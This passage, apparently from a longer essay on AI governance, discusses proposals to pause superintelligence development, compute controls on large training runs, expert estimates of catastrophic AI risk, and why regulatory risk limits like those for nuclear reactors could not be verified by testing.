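Anyone who accepts all of Yampolskiy's premises has good reason to want a ban on superintelligence, but in 2016 he and Spellchecker rejected such a ban. They saw no conceivable way to enforce a rule of "Don't ever build them", and thought that restricting technology so severely was neither practical nor desirable. Hardware was becoming cheaper, so they thought the first general AI might be built in somebody's garage. They allowed that awareness of the danger might lead researchers to hold back, as it had, at least for a time, with chemical and biological weapons and human cloning.

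By 2024 Yampolskiy had moved toward a ban. In his interview with Lex Fridman, he proposed a pause that would last until developers could demonstrate specific safety capabilities, rather than until a set date. The pause would never end if he is right that permanent control is impossible, but developers could resume as soon as they proved him wrong. This puts the burden of proof on developers and lets him support a pause without first convincing others that control is impossible.

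Small developers working with few resources have not been the main problem so far. Only a handful of companies train models large enough to fall under California's SB 53, and they need huge data centers that a government can find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to take advantage of this by restricting large training runs and tracking the chips they need. Such controls would become harder to enforce as developers found ways to get the same capability from less computing power, so small developers may become a bigger problem later.

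Calls to slow down have also come from inside the industry. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, and that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, so supporters of a pause usually want an agreement between governments.

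Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to making it the main defense. The extra time helps only if people use it to improve alignment, monitoring or backup systems. A five-year pause without any such work would delay the danger by five years without reducing it.

### Numerical limits on risk

Aviation and nuclear regulators set a maximum rate for catastrophic failures, and governments could do the same for AI, but the limit would have to be much stricter. Nuclear engineers use a figure of one in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor core. If regulators allowed the same chance of human extinction, the average toll would be about 800,000 deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. Reducing that to 80 deaths a year would require a limit of one in 100 million. Neither average counts the people who would never be born.

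Experts' estimates are far above such limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

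These estimates are personal judgments about differently worded outcomes, mostly without a date, and nobody can check them against a record of past extinctions. They could easily be ten times too high, but a risk one-tenth as large would still be far above what regulators accept for a reactor.

Testing could not show that a system met the limit. By the 3/*n* rule, a limit of one in 100 million a year would require 300 million years of operation without a failure. Running many copies at once would not do much to shorten that time, because copies of the same model share the same flaws and might all fail on the same day. The evidence would have to come from an understanding of how the system works, and METR's reviews suggest that developers can't yet provide enough evidence for even a much weaker claim about much weaker systems. If a government set such a limit and demanded proof before anyone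 built a superintelligent system, it would therefore be imposing, for now, the pause that Yampolskiy proposed.
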